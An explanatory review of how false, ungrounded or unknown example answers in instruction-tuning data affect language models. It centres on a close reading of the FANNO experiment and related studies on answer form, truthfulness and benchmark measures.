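# Hallucinated answers in instruction-tuning data and their effect on language models

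## Instruction tuning and the three ways an answer can be hallucinated

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a language model to answer requests. Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A base model does little except continue text. Given the line "What is the capital of Tanzania?", it may well produce more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers then train the model further on a much smaller collection of requests, each paired with an example answer, and the model learns to imitate the answers.

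Many example answers in instruction-tuning data contain claims that are wrong or that their writer had no basis for. Researchers disagree about how these answers affect models trained on them. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the meaning of "hallucinated", which can mean that an answer contradicts the facts, goes beyond a document it should have followed, or contains things the model being trained cannot recall.

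Training rarely ends with instruction tuning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as the first of several stages, followed by reinforcement learning and related methods. These later stages can change a model's behavior considerably. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. Asked for 500 short biographies, the model refused 9 requests after instruction tuning and 229 after the last stage. So a fault that instruction tuning introduces may be gone, or at least hidden, in the finished model.

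### The training loss

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For a request *x* and an example answer *y* made of *T* tokens, the loss, as *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) sets it out, is

$$L(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, and each term is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example answer, given the request and the answer so far. The sum covers only the answer, with the request serving as context. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary language-model training, where every token counts. The two are otherwise the same, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that pretraining, which produces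 the base model, also uses this loss, at a much larger scale.

The loss depends on the probability the model gives each token, not on whether the answer is true. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Tanzania, gives "Dar es Salaam" a probability of 0.6 and "Dodoma", the correct answer, a probability of 0.02, and treat each name as one token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.5 for an example with the false answer and 3.9 for an example with the true one. Training on the true answer therefore changes this model more. Because less probable tokens produce larger corrections, the loss is indirectly linked to what the model can recall, since the model will usually give a low probability to a fact it cannot recall.

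*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared base models with their tuned versions on examples from the Tülu v2 training collection, and found that the average probability of the answers stayed almost the same, except in the Mistral model. This is only weak evidence that tuning doesn't teach a great many facts, because an average over whole answers could easily hide a large change in the few tokens that carry a name or a date.

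### Where example answers come from

In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) sort instruction data by whether researchers converted it from existing datasets into requests and answers, people wrote it as new examples, or a language model wrote it. A model that writes example answers for another model is called a teacher model. Some teacher models work from documents, which is a fourth way to produce instruction data. Errors get into the data in all four cases.

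A single faulty template or label column spoils a whole converted task. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared each task in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of about 1,600 converted tasks, before and after its last round of peer review. They found 17 tasks in which at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error. In one example from the collection, the passage explains how twins can have different fathers, but the stored answer to whether this is possible is "No".

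Human-written answers aren't guaranteed to be accurate either. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the 15,000 examples in the Dolly dataset. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 5, and only 2,996 examples scored 4.5 or higher.

The best-known case of the teacher route is Alpaca, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built at Stanford. They started with 175 requests and answers written by people, showed samples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and had it write 52,000 new requests with answers for less than $500. They then tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on the result. The teacher had no documents to consult, and its recall of facts was unreliable. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked it for biographies in *FActScore*, they found support in Wikipedia for only about 42% of its claims, yet it declined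 just 0.5% of the requests.

The Alpaca data contain the kinds of errors one would expect from such a teacher. One request asks for a summary of a New York Times article but supplies only a web address. The teacher could not open it and wrote a summary anyway. Another asks for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The answer correctly gives the sum as 34 but then divides by 5 and gets 6.4 instead of 6.8. Taori and colleagues reported that the tuned model hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. That mistake may not have come from the tuning data, because LLaMA 7B is a small model and may have had the capital wrong before tuning.

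The share of Alpaca's answers that are hallucinated is hard to estimate. ChatGPT rated only 9,229 of the 52,002 answers at 4.5 or above, but about 39,000 reached 4.0, so most of the answers rejected for falling below 4.5 missed it narrowly. A low rating also doesn't necessarily mean that an answer contains an invented fact. Weber-Genzel and colleagues confirmed 146 faulty examples in a sample drawn from Alpaca and a cleaned version of it. Only 14 had a factual or arithmetical error, while 77 had some kind of noise, such as a stray "no input" marker.

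Giving a teacher model documents does not rule out hallucinated answers, because a document can be wrong and the teacher can misread it or add to it. In *FANNO* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2024), the teacher screens web pages, keeps 6% of them, and writes requests based on those. It then answers each request with and without a retrieved document and picks the answer it rates higher. The search assistant PerplexityAI gives a rough idea of how often errors occur even with documents. Min and colleagues found Wikipedia support for 71.5% of the claims in its biographies, a much higher share than for text-davinci-003. They looked closely at 30 of the unsupported claims and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia, and that in one case Wikipedia was at fault.

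### False, ungrounded and unknown answers

Researchers usually divide hallucinations into two kinds. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality, whether a model's claims agree with the facts, from faithfulness, whether the document given to the model supports those claims. Applied to training data, this distinction gives two kinds of bad answer. A false answer contradicts the facts, while an ungrounded answer makes claims that the supplied document does not support, whether or not they are true.

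An example answer in the training data can also be unknown, meaning that it contains claims the base model cannot recall by itself. Even a correct answer can be unknown in this sense. Becker and colleagues build their study on this idea, and they point out that a known claim can be false, since a base model may have learned a mistake and repeat it reliably.

In an invented example, the request is "What is Dar es Salaam?" and the document is one sentence from an old guidebook: "Dar es Salaam, the capital of Tanzania, is a port on the Indian Ocean." When asked in several wordings without the document, the base model consistently recalls three things about the city and nothing else: that it is a port on the Indian Ocean, that it is the largest city in Tanzania, and (wrongly) that it is the capital.

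| Candidate answer | False? | Ungrounded? | Unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a port on the Indian Ocean. | no | no | no |
| It is the largest city in Tanzania. | no | yes | no |
| It was the capital until 1974. | no | yes | yes |
| It is the capital of Tanzania. | yes | no | no |
| It hosted the 1978 All-Africa Games. | yes | yes | yes |

A fact-checker would delete the last two answers. Someone checking against the guidebook would keep the fourth but delete the second and third, which are true. A filter based on the model's knowledge would also keep the fourth, and would treat the correct date of 1974 and the invented Games as equally bad. If the guidebook had mentioned 1974, the third answer would be grounded but still unknown to the model, because the test of knowledge is what the model recalls without help. This matters when the teacher sees a document that the finished training example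 leaves out, because the student then has to produce the document's contents from memory.

Whether an answer is false depends on the facts, so a false answer is false for every model trained on it. Whether an answer is unknown, however, depends on the base model, and the same dataset can contain mostly known answers for a large model and mostly unknown answers for a small one.

Researchers can't read a model's knowledge directly from its parameters, so they estimate it from behavior. Becker and colleagues write five questions about each claim and sample two replies to each question from the base model. They count the claim as known if at least two questions get a reply that supports it and no more than two get a reply that contradicts it. By this test, the small model Qwen3-4B-Base knew 79.4% of the factual claims in a collection of crowd-written answers. The exact figure depends on the thresholds,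 but it suggests that unknown claims are common even in data written by people.

### How studies measure the effects

The studies rely on a handful of measures, each with weaknesses of its own.

The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice. MMLU, the most common, has four-option questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects. The score is the percentage the model gets right, so guessing earns about 25. Instruction tuning tends to change the score little. When Zhu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, its MMLU score went from 45.8 to between 45.6 and 47.1.

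TruthfulQA scores changed much more in the same experiment, from 39.0 to between 39.0 and 51.0. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the benchmark's 817 questions to invite common misconceptions, for instance about what happens if you smash a mirror. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. The score now known as MC2 is the share of the model's total probability for these answers that goes to the true ones, averaged over the questions. For example, a model might give two true answers ("the mirror shatters", "you may cut yourself") probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and two false ones (seven years of bad luck, a death in the family) 0.05 and 0.01. Its score for that question would be 0.04 / 0.10, or 0.4.

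The probability of a reference answer comes from adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as *TruthFlow* (2025) explains. That sum is the training loss with its sign reversed. The model writes nothing for MC2 and has no chance to refuse. Simple test-taking tricks can also raise the score, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators.

Min and colleagues' FActScore evaluates long answers by splitting each one into short statements, each with one piece of information, and checking every statement against a source, normally Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its statements that the source supports, and the model's score is the average over the requests it answered. If the source supports 8 of 10 statements in one biography and 3 of 6 in another, and the model refuses to write a third, the model's FActScore is the average of 80% and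 50%, or 65%.

Some later work, including that of Becker and colleagues, counts a refusal as a perfect answer, which would raise the same model's score to 77%. One of Becker and colleagues' models refused to write 252 of 500 biographies and scored 76.4, although the source supported only 56.2% of the claims it did make. Scores from the two conventions are therefore not comparable.

Document-faithfulness scores check answers against the supplied document instead of Wikipedia. Some measure the share of claims, or of whole answers, that the document supports, as judged by a person or another model. Others use tasks that only a faithful model can pass. In NQ-Swap, one of the tests that Hong and colleagues use, the correct answer in a passage is replaced with a random name of the same kind, and the model scores only if it repeats the wrong name. A model can therefore become more faithful but less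 factual. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B scored 4.6 points higher than the base model on their faithfulness tasks and 4.7 points lower on their factuality tasks. Vicuna 7B, a tuned Llama 2, instead lost 0.8 points on faithfulness and gained 11.3 on factuality.

Win rates measure general quality. A judge, usually a strong language model, compares two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. AlpacaEval, a common version, uses 805 requests and reports the percentage that a model wins. Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position in the pair, so Chen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts conflicted. A judge may pick a false answer, so a win does not show that the answer is true.

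### Three views of the harm

The first view is that example answers mainly teach a model the form of a helpful reply (its length, tone and layout). On this view, the model gets its facts from earlier training, so errors in the examples do little damage.

The second is that a model trained to imitate false answers learns to answer falsely. Chen and colleagues call incorrect examples detrimental and filter them out of their data.

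John Schulman of OpenAI put forward the third view in remarks reported in The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open source models*. He argued that the damage comes from answers the base model lacks the knowledge to support, even true ones, because imitating them teaches the model to answer whether or not it can recall the facts.

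## The experiment that compared direct, cautious, document-faithful and adaptive answers

The three views predict different results for a simple experiment. A teacher model answers the same requests in several ways, some more truthful than others, and a separate copy of one base model is trained on each set of answers. If only form matters, and the sets are alike in form, the copies should perform about equally well. If false answers teach falsehood, the copy trained on the most truthful set should perform best. If the damage comes from answers beyond the base model's knowledge, the best copy should be the one trained on the set closest to what the base model can already recall.

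Zhu and colleagues ran something close to this experiment in the first version of *FANNO*, from August 2024. The answers they describe as full of fabrications did best. *FANNO* (short for "free annotator") mainly presents a method for making instruction data cheaply, and the comparison is in one small table near the end.

### How the requests came about

The teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, a small open model that was already instruction-tuned. Zhu and colleagues took the first 500,000 documents of RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages, cut them into segments and removed duplicates. The teacher then judged whether each text was useless or ambiguous, contained private information such as names or phone numbers, or was an advertisement. Clustering reduced the number of texts on similar topics, which left about 30,000. None of the screening prompts in the appendix concerns whether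 a text is true.

For 200 of these texts, the teacher wrote requests under every combination of four demands (such as creativity), ten task types (such as summarization) and two sentence forms (command or question). This gave 80 prompts per text, and about 1,000 requests remained after filtering. The prompt specified that whoever answered would not see the text, so the request could not refer to it.

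These 1,000 requests served as seeds for more. The teacher saw a new text along with five existing requests, labeled as counterexamples, and had to write something completely different. A formula from the study of gambling machines, the upper confidence bound, decided which seeds to show:

$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{x}_s + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here the first term is the quality of seed *s*, *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the procedure has picked that seed, and *C* is a constant. Zhu and colleagues measured a request's quality by its length in words. Suppose *C* is 10 and 100 rounds have passed. A 40-word seed with eight earlier picks scores 50.7, and a 30-word seed with one earlier pick scores 60.3, so the procedure picks the shorter one next. Over many rounds the formula still favors long requests, and the requests did get longer. One published example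 is a request for a team of nutritionists and chefs to plan a charity gala menu based on natural sweeteners, with options for three kinds of allergy and as little food waste as possible.

The full dataset has 16,000 examples. Zhu and colleagues trained the student models on it with LoRA, which saves computation by adjusting a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

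### Four answers to each request

The experiment used about 1,000 requests that call for expert knowledge, and the teacher model answered each one in four ways. For the direct answer, it was instructed to respond regardless of correctness. For the cautious answer, it could state that it did not know. It based the document-faithful answer solely on supplied documents, and for the adaptive answer it used whatever was relevant in them.

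The experiment then tested one student model per training set on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short everyday description). The paper does not name the student model next to the results, but it is almost certainly LLaMA 2 7B. The paper's other runs with that model also score about 46 on MMLU and 79 on HellaSwag, while its tuned Mistral 7B models score about 60 and 82 to 85.

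| Training answers | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 54.86 | 79.33 | 45.56 | 47.40 | 56.79 |
| Cautious | 54.44 | 79.17 | 45.88 | 47.29 | 56.69 |
| Document-faithful | 55.03 | 78.63 | 45.66 | 42.82 | 55.54 |
| Adaptive | 55.63 | 78.71 | 45.86 | 42.76 | 55.74 |
| None (LLaMA 2 7B base) | 54.10 | 78.71 | 45.80 | 38.96 | 54.39 |

(For the base model the paper prints an average of 50.76, which doesn't match its own four scores.)

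Direct answers scored an average of 1.25 points higher than document-faithful ones across the four benchmarks, and about nine tenths of that gap came from TruthfulQA. Direct answers led by 4.58 points on TruthfulQA and 0.70 on HellaSwag, but trailed by 0.17 on ARC and 0.10 on MMLU. Without TruthfulQA, the averages are 60.07 for adaptive answers, 59.92 for direct, 59.83 for cautious and 59.77 for document-faithful, all within 0.3 points of one another.

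Training on document-faithful answers raised the TruthfulQA score almost 4 points above the untuned model's. The result was slightly better than training the same base model on LIMA, a well-known set of 1,000 hand-selected examples, which brought it to 41.32. The student trained on a thousand direct answers scored higher than Meta's own chat version of LLaMA 2 (44.59). The large gain from direct answers may therefore be more unusual than the small gain from document-faithful ones.

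### The same comparison at full size

Documents also lowered the score in an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one part of a method at a time. The last two rows below use simpler requests, which the teacher wrote from the texts without the later refinements.

| Requests | Teacher answered from | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | memory | 55.63 | 79.45 | 46.84 | 51.01 | 58.23 |
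| Full method | the original web text | 55.46 | 78.31 | 44.99 | 45.68 | 56.11 |
| Full method | retrieved Wikipedia introductions | 55.29 | 78.41 | 45.80 | 45.37 | 56.22 |
| Full method | a larger Wikipedia collection | 55.03 | 78.46 | 47.02 | 46.26 | 56.69 |
| Simple, from screened texts | memory | 55.46 | 78.51 | 46.00 | 45.85 | 56.44 |
| Simple, from unscreened texts | memory | 54.44 | 78.66 | 44.69 | 46.02 | 55.95 |

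Each of the three kinds of document lowered the student's score by about 5 points on TruthfulQA and about 1 point on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA still accounts for most of the gap, but its share is smaller here, between 63% and 77%.

In the two bottom rows, the teacher answered without any document, and the students still scored only about 46 on TruthfulQA. Changing the requests moved the score by as much as adding documents did. Perhaps both changes affect the score through something else, such as the length or layout of the answers. Long, demanding requests plausibly lead to long, structured answers, and a teacher that has to stick to a short web text plausibly writes less. Zhu and colleagues don't report the lengths of the answers, so this is a guess.

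The paper also describes its best run, the full version, inconsistently. In the method section, the teacher chooses between answers written with and without documents, but the discussion of the ablation treats the full version as using only direct answers. The results section attributes the gain on TruthfulQA to retrieved documents, but the ablation contradicts this explanation.

### Does truthfulness matter less?

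Zhu and colleagues state their conclusion in the heading "Truthfulness is Less Important for Capability Activation". Below it, they write more cautiously that the result might suggest that human-like and consistent answers can improve a model even when they contain false information. This is close to the first view, which researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The conclusion depends on the direct answers being less truthful than the document-based ones, but the paper reports no rate of false claims for any of the four sets. It says only that the direct answers contain a lot of fabrication. That is plausible for a small teacher model answering from memory, but nobody had checked the accuracy of the web pages used for the document-based answers.

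It is also unclear how faithful the document-faithful answers were. *Genie* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) describes another method in which a model writes questions and answers from passages. Annotators judged only 53% of those answers faithful to the passage, and 76% after automatic filters removed the worst. Some of the unfaithful answers added correct information that was missing from the passage. Zhu and colleagues mention no comparable check on their four sets.

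The direct and cautious sets should be the cleaner test, since neither involved a document. Their TruthfulQA scores differ by only 0.11, but the answers in the two sets may have been nearly the same. The appendix includes two general prompts for writing answers, one with a document and one without, and both already instruct the teacher not to share false information when it doesn't know something. The paper doesn't include the four prompts used for this experiment, so it's unclear whether the direct setting dropped that instruction.

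The teacher had few occasions for caution with these requests. The published examples of expert-level requests include designing exercises on the French conditional and streamlining patient registration at a clinic. Such requests call for plans and advice, which offer less to get wrong than a biography does, and "I don't know" would be an odd reply to them. The screening for private information probably also removed many pages that name people.

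### The missing document

The student was trained only on requests and answers, without the source documents, and it took the benchmarks without documents too. One request asks how to speed up a WordPress site for logged-in users without a certain caching tool. If the source page recommends an obscure plugin, the document-faithful answer would name it, while a direct answer would list the usual caching methods. The teacher can take the plugin's name from the page, but the student has to produce it from the request alone. If the student has no prior knowledge of the plugin, this example trains it to name things it doesn't know about.

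The document-faithful answers may be better grounded and more often true, but they may also more often contain facts the student hasn't learned, and the experiment changes all three at once. Direct answers come from what a 7-billion-parameter teacher learned in training. The student is about the same size and also learned from a great deal of web text, so it has probably already learned much of what those answers contain. The third view therefore predicts that document-based answers will do worse, so the result can't favor the first view over it. The result is also weak evidence for the third view, because nobody tested which facts LLaMA 2 had already learned. Training with the document in the prompt would remove this difficulty, but it would also teach a different skill, using a document.

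### What the TruthfulQA score can show

The evidence also depends heavily on one benchmark. TruthfulQA is about common misconceptions, and Lin and colleagues dropped many draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. An invented plugin or a wrong date is a different kind of error, and scores for the two kinds can move in opposite directions. Becker and colleagues trained a model on its own answers after removing claims that Wikipedia didn't support. Its FActScore on biographies was higher than with ordinary tuning (39.9 against 34.1), but its TruthfulQA score was lower (52.2 against 54.4). Zhu and colleagues did not check the claims in their students' long answers. They used AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which both test written answers, elsewhere in the paper, but did not report either score for the four sets.

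The teacher's own habits could explain part of the gap. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scores 66.79 on TruthfulQA, far above every student in the paper. When it answers from memory, its answers may carry over the habits behind that score, such as correcting mistaken premises. Giving it a document could weaken this effect by pulling its answers toward the wording of a web page. Two other runs in the paper fit this explanation. LLaMA 2 trained on Alpaca's requests scored 41.43 with answers from text-davinci-003 and 51.02 with answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. But GPT-4's answers are presumably also more accurate, and probably better written, so this comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's habits either.

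Some of the 4.6-point gap could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report a single run per set, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary if the same training were repeated. We can, however, put an upper bound on the error from the choice of questions. Each of the 817 questions is scored between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of those scores can't exceed 0.5. The standard error of a model's score is therefore at most 0.5 / √817, or 1.7 points, and that of a difference between two independent scores is at most 2.5 points. The gap is almost twice that maximum. The real error is probably smaller, because both students answered the same questions.

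The effect of randomness in training is harder to judge. After a few hundred examples were removed from the GPT-4 version of Alpaca and others repaired, LLaMA 2 scored half a point lower on TruthfulQA, but Mistral 7B scored 8 points higher, rising from 43.98 to 52.00. When scores can change that much, a single 5-point difference would not mean much. But the student models trained on document-based answers scored lower in all five such runs, two with the small set of requests and three with the full one, and the drop was always between 4.6 and 5.6 points. The effect on the benchmark is therefore probably real, and the doubts are mostly about its cause.

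### A similar experiment with claim-by-claim checks

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to testing the conclusion. The researchers trained three small chat models on short texts about people, book and film plots, and medical terms. Some of the texts came from Wikipedia, and the model being trained had written the others. Each model then wrote about new subjects, and a program checked every claim against Wikipedia. The researchers ran the procedure with three random seeds and kept the number of claims per training text equal across conditions.

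When the researchers picked claims at random from the model's own texts, the trained model was more accurate than one trained on Wikipedia text in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues that answers from memory, mistakes included, can be better training material than text from a reliable source. But when the researchers kept only claims that Wikipedia supported, accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 7 to 20 percentage points. Both sets of claims came from the model's own texts, so the improvement came from removing false claims, not from changing the writer.

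That is evidence against the idea that truthfulness hardly matters, at least if the aim is a model that makes fewer false claims. It doesn't show whether the second or third view is right, because the false claims in a model's own writing are often about things it doesn't know, so a filter that removes false claims will also remove many unknown ones. The setup also differs from FANNO's, because these models had already been instruction-tuned and learned from their own texts, without a separate teacher.

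### The published version

Zhu and colleagues' July 2025 version of the paper omits the four-way table and the heading about truthfulness. It keeps the ablation on documents and names LLaMA 2 7B as the student. It lists the teacher as Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.3, but the scores match those reported with version 0.2 in the earlier paper to two decimal places, so at least one of the labels is presumably wrong. The ablation now has a single row for retrieved documents, with the scores previously listed for the larger Wikipedia collection.

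Zhu and colleagues have also changed their explanation. They now suggest that the document may contain distracting or biased information, and that a conflict between it and the teacher's own knowledge may harm performance. They add that the trained model will have no documents, so it is better for the teacher to write the answers without them. In the new version of FANNO, the teacher always answers from memory.

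The second point is sensible and fits the problem of the missing document. The first is harder to reconcile with the table that Zhu and colleagues dropped. If the trouble came from the teacher mixing two sources that disagree, a teacher that used only the document should have avoided most of it. Yet the document-faithful set scored 42.82 on TruthfulQA, almost the same as the 42.76 for the adaptive set, where the teacher was freer to mix. A conflict between the document and the student's knowledge would fit those scores better. Zhu and colleagues did not test either possibility, which they could have done by separating requests where the document agreed with the teacher from those where it didn't.

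The paper still lists as a limitation that the answers don't depend entirely on the documents, which puts hallucinations into the training data, and says the answers need to rely more on the supplied context. The ablation suggests that this change would lower the benchmark scores, a conflict the paper doesn't address.

The published version also adds a comparison with Genie, whose answers come from documents. Zhu and colleagues used a newer teacher, Tülu 3 8B, to produce 10,000 examples by each method, then tuned Llama 3 8B on each set. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on FANNO data had a win rate of 30.1%, compared with 2.0% for the one trained on Genie data. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult requests, the win rates were 31.6% and 2.0%. When the student was Mistral 7B, the model trained on Genie data scored below 1% on both benchmarks.

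The use of documents alone can't explain a difference this large. In Genie the teacher writes question and answer together, following four examples, and Yehudai and colleagues report average answer lengths of about 65 to 100 words for their own question-answering datasets. The new version of FANNO picks its seeds by answer length. Length can't fully explain the difference either, because Genie gets only 2.5% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval score, against 30.1% for FANNO. Genie's requests are also mostly questions about a passage, while FANNO's are elaborate tasks much like those in the benchmarks. Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca, reached 16.7% on AlpacaEval with the same teacher and no documents, so FANNO's lead comes partly from its requests.

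Genie is meant to train models that answer from a document supplied with the question, and Yehudai and colleagues measured its success by how faithful those models were to the document. Win rates don't measure faithfulness, so a model trained on Genie's data could lose nearly every comparison on AlpacaEval and still make fewer unsupported claims when given a document.

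## The view that the form of an answer matters more than its truth

The FANNO experiment seemed to suggest that invented claims in training answers do little harm. The usual explanation for such a result is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. A base model can continue a quiz, a forum argument or a patient explanation. On this account, tuning makes the explanation its default, but the facts come from pretraining.

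Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a small number of examples should then be enough. They collected 1,000, mostly popular answers from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, along with stories from Reddit and 200 answers of their own, and tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model's answers to 300 new requests with those of other models. They tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations can't teach a model much, so most of the ability must have been there already.

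One of their own experiments shows that answer quality still matters. They trained LLaMA 7B on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered or unfiltered, and ChatGPT rated the model trained on filtered answers half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale. But the filters selected for high votes, length and an impersonal tone, so the gain could have come from better facts or better form.

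### The argument in steps

The hypothesis doesn't mention false answers. To conclude that they are mostly harmless, one needs four premises:

1. A tuned model's facts come from pretraining.
2. Tuning changes the manner of the model's replies and leaves those facts nearly untouched.
3. A false answer can demonstrate the right manner as well as a true one.
4. The manner does not itself lead the model to make false claims.

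A simple argument supports the premise that tuning doesn't change the facts a model has learned. Every example in a dataset like LIMA trains the model toward the same style of answer, so their effects add up. The errors concern unrelated subjects, and each may appear only once, while the pretraining text contains many true statements that contradict it. One answer that calls Dar es Salaam the capital of Tanzania should have little effect on a model that has learned otherwise from thousands of pages.

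The premise about manner is easier to overlook. Manner includes how long an answer is and how readily the model gives one. A model that has learned to write four confident paragraphs on any subject has to fill them even when it knows very little about the subject.

### Answers without requests, and misleading examples

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained two 7B base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on only the answers from the LIMA data, such as a tiramisu recipe without the request for it. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, the two models won 43.3% and 43.7% of comparisons with versions tuned on requests and answers together, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which models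 also learned to follow instructions without training on any.

The likely reason is that base models can already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues gave untuned Llama 2 requests from the Alpaca data and, for each one, compared the probability of the real answer with that of an answer to a different request. The real answer was more probable 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. The base model can apparently pick out the answer that fits, but it gives a higher probability to text that isn't an answer at all.

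Even less training had a partial effect. Llama 2 tuned only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons with the fully tuned version, and could write recipes when asked. Hewitt and colleagues then tested the model without tuning it on any example answers. They adjusted its output with three handwritten rules, which made it more likely to stop as the text grew longer, penalized repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. This version won 24.4% of comparisons with the fully tuned model.

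These results are good evidence that tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They provide much less evidence about the effect of errors. Removing the requests from LIMA doesn't make any claim in the answers false, and false claims might still harm a model that can learn from examples without facts.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks, with a task description and a worked example in each prompt. A version trained with incorrect answers in the worked examples did almost as well on new tasks as one trained with correct answers when there were up to 50 training instances per task, but fell slightly behind at 200. Kung and Peng suspected that the models mainly learned what kind of output to give. On classification tasks, training on one instance per task raised accuracy from about 13%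 to 43%, but random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6%.

However, the wrong answers in this experiment were in the prompt, and the answers the model learned to imitate were correct. The result shows that a model can learn to ignore a misleading example in its prompt, but not what happens when it is trained to reproduce one.

*Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) compares two training sets built from the same questions, all of which a base model had got wrong. One set had the correct answers, and the other had the model's own wrong answers. Models trained on the wrong answers did significantly better, including on questions from other subjects. So false answers can be the better training material, at least when they are the answers the model already gives. But the result also conflicts with the idea that only form matters. The answers in the two sets were probably alike in form,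 so if only form mattered, the sets should have worked equally well.

### Training on wrong reasoning

Newer evidence that form matters comes from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before giving a final answer. Developers often train these models on reasoning written by another model, and usually discard examples with wrong final answers.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected about 4,600 correct solutions to math problems from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and an equal number with wrong final answers. They made further sets by damaging the correct solutions in various ways, then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, on each set. Each copy's score is its average over four math benchmarks.

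| Solutions used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, with 50% of digits randomized | 64.2 |
| Correct, with 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| Correct, with all digits randomized | 2.7 |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

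Training on wrong answers preserved two thirds of the gain. Most of the missing third comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the model trained on correct solutions solved three more. Shuffling the reasoning steps removed the whole gain. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect.

The collapse when all digits are random shows that content does matter at some point, and there may be a simple reason it comes so late. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the replacements), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The training loss is lowest for a model that matches these proportions, so the correct digit remains its most likely choice. When every digit is random, each appears 10% of the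 time, and the data no longer indicates which is correct.

Random errors in arithmetic can cancel out across many examples, but errors in hallucinated claims rarely do. A popular misconception is wrong in the same way each time, and an invented date may be the only statement on its subject in the dataset, so no other examples would offset it.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared wrong solutions with correct ones written by people. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Gemma 2 27B and used them to train smaller models. On grade-school math, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 29% after training on human solutions, 38% with the larger model's correct solutions and 40% with its wrong ones. On harder competition problems, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%. (With 500 test problems, the two-point lead of wrong solutions over human ones could easily be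 chance.)

The researchers explain the result partly by the form of the solutions. The human solutions had a higher loss at the start of training than the wrong solutions, 0.86 against 0.58, which suggests that they were less natural for the small model. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing the mathematics, the score rose from 17% to 20%. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, paraphrased human solutions gave the best score of the four kinds, 37%.

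The solutions with wrong final answers were mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten of them and found only minor problems, such as arithmetic slips, in six. Of ten solutions with correct final answers, four were fundamentally flawed. A wrong final answer is therefore a poor guide to how many false steps a solution contains.

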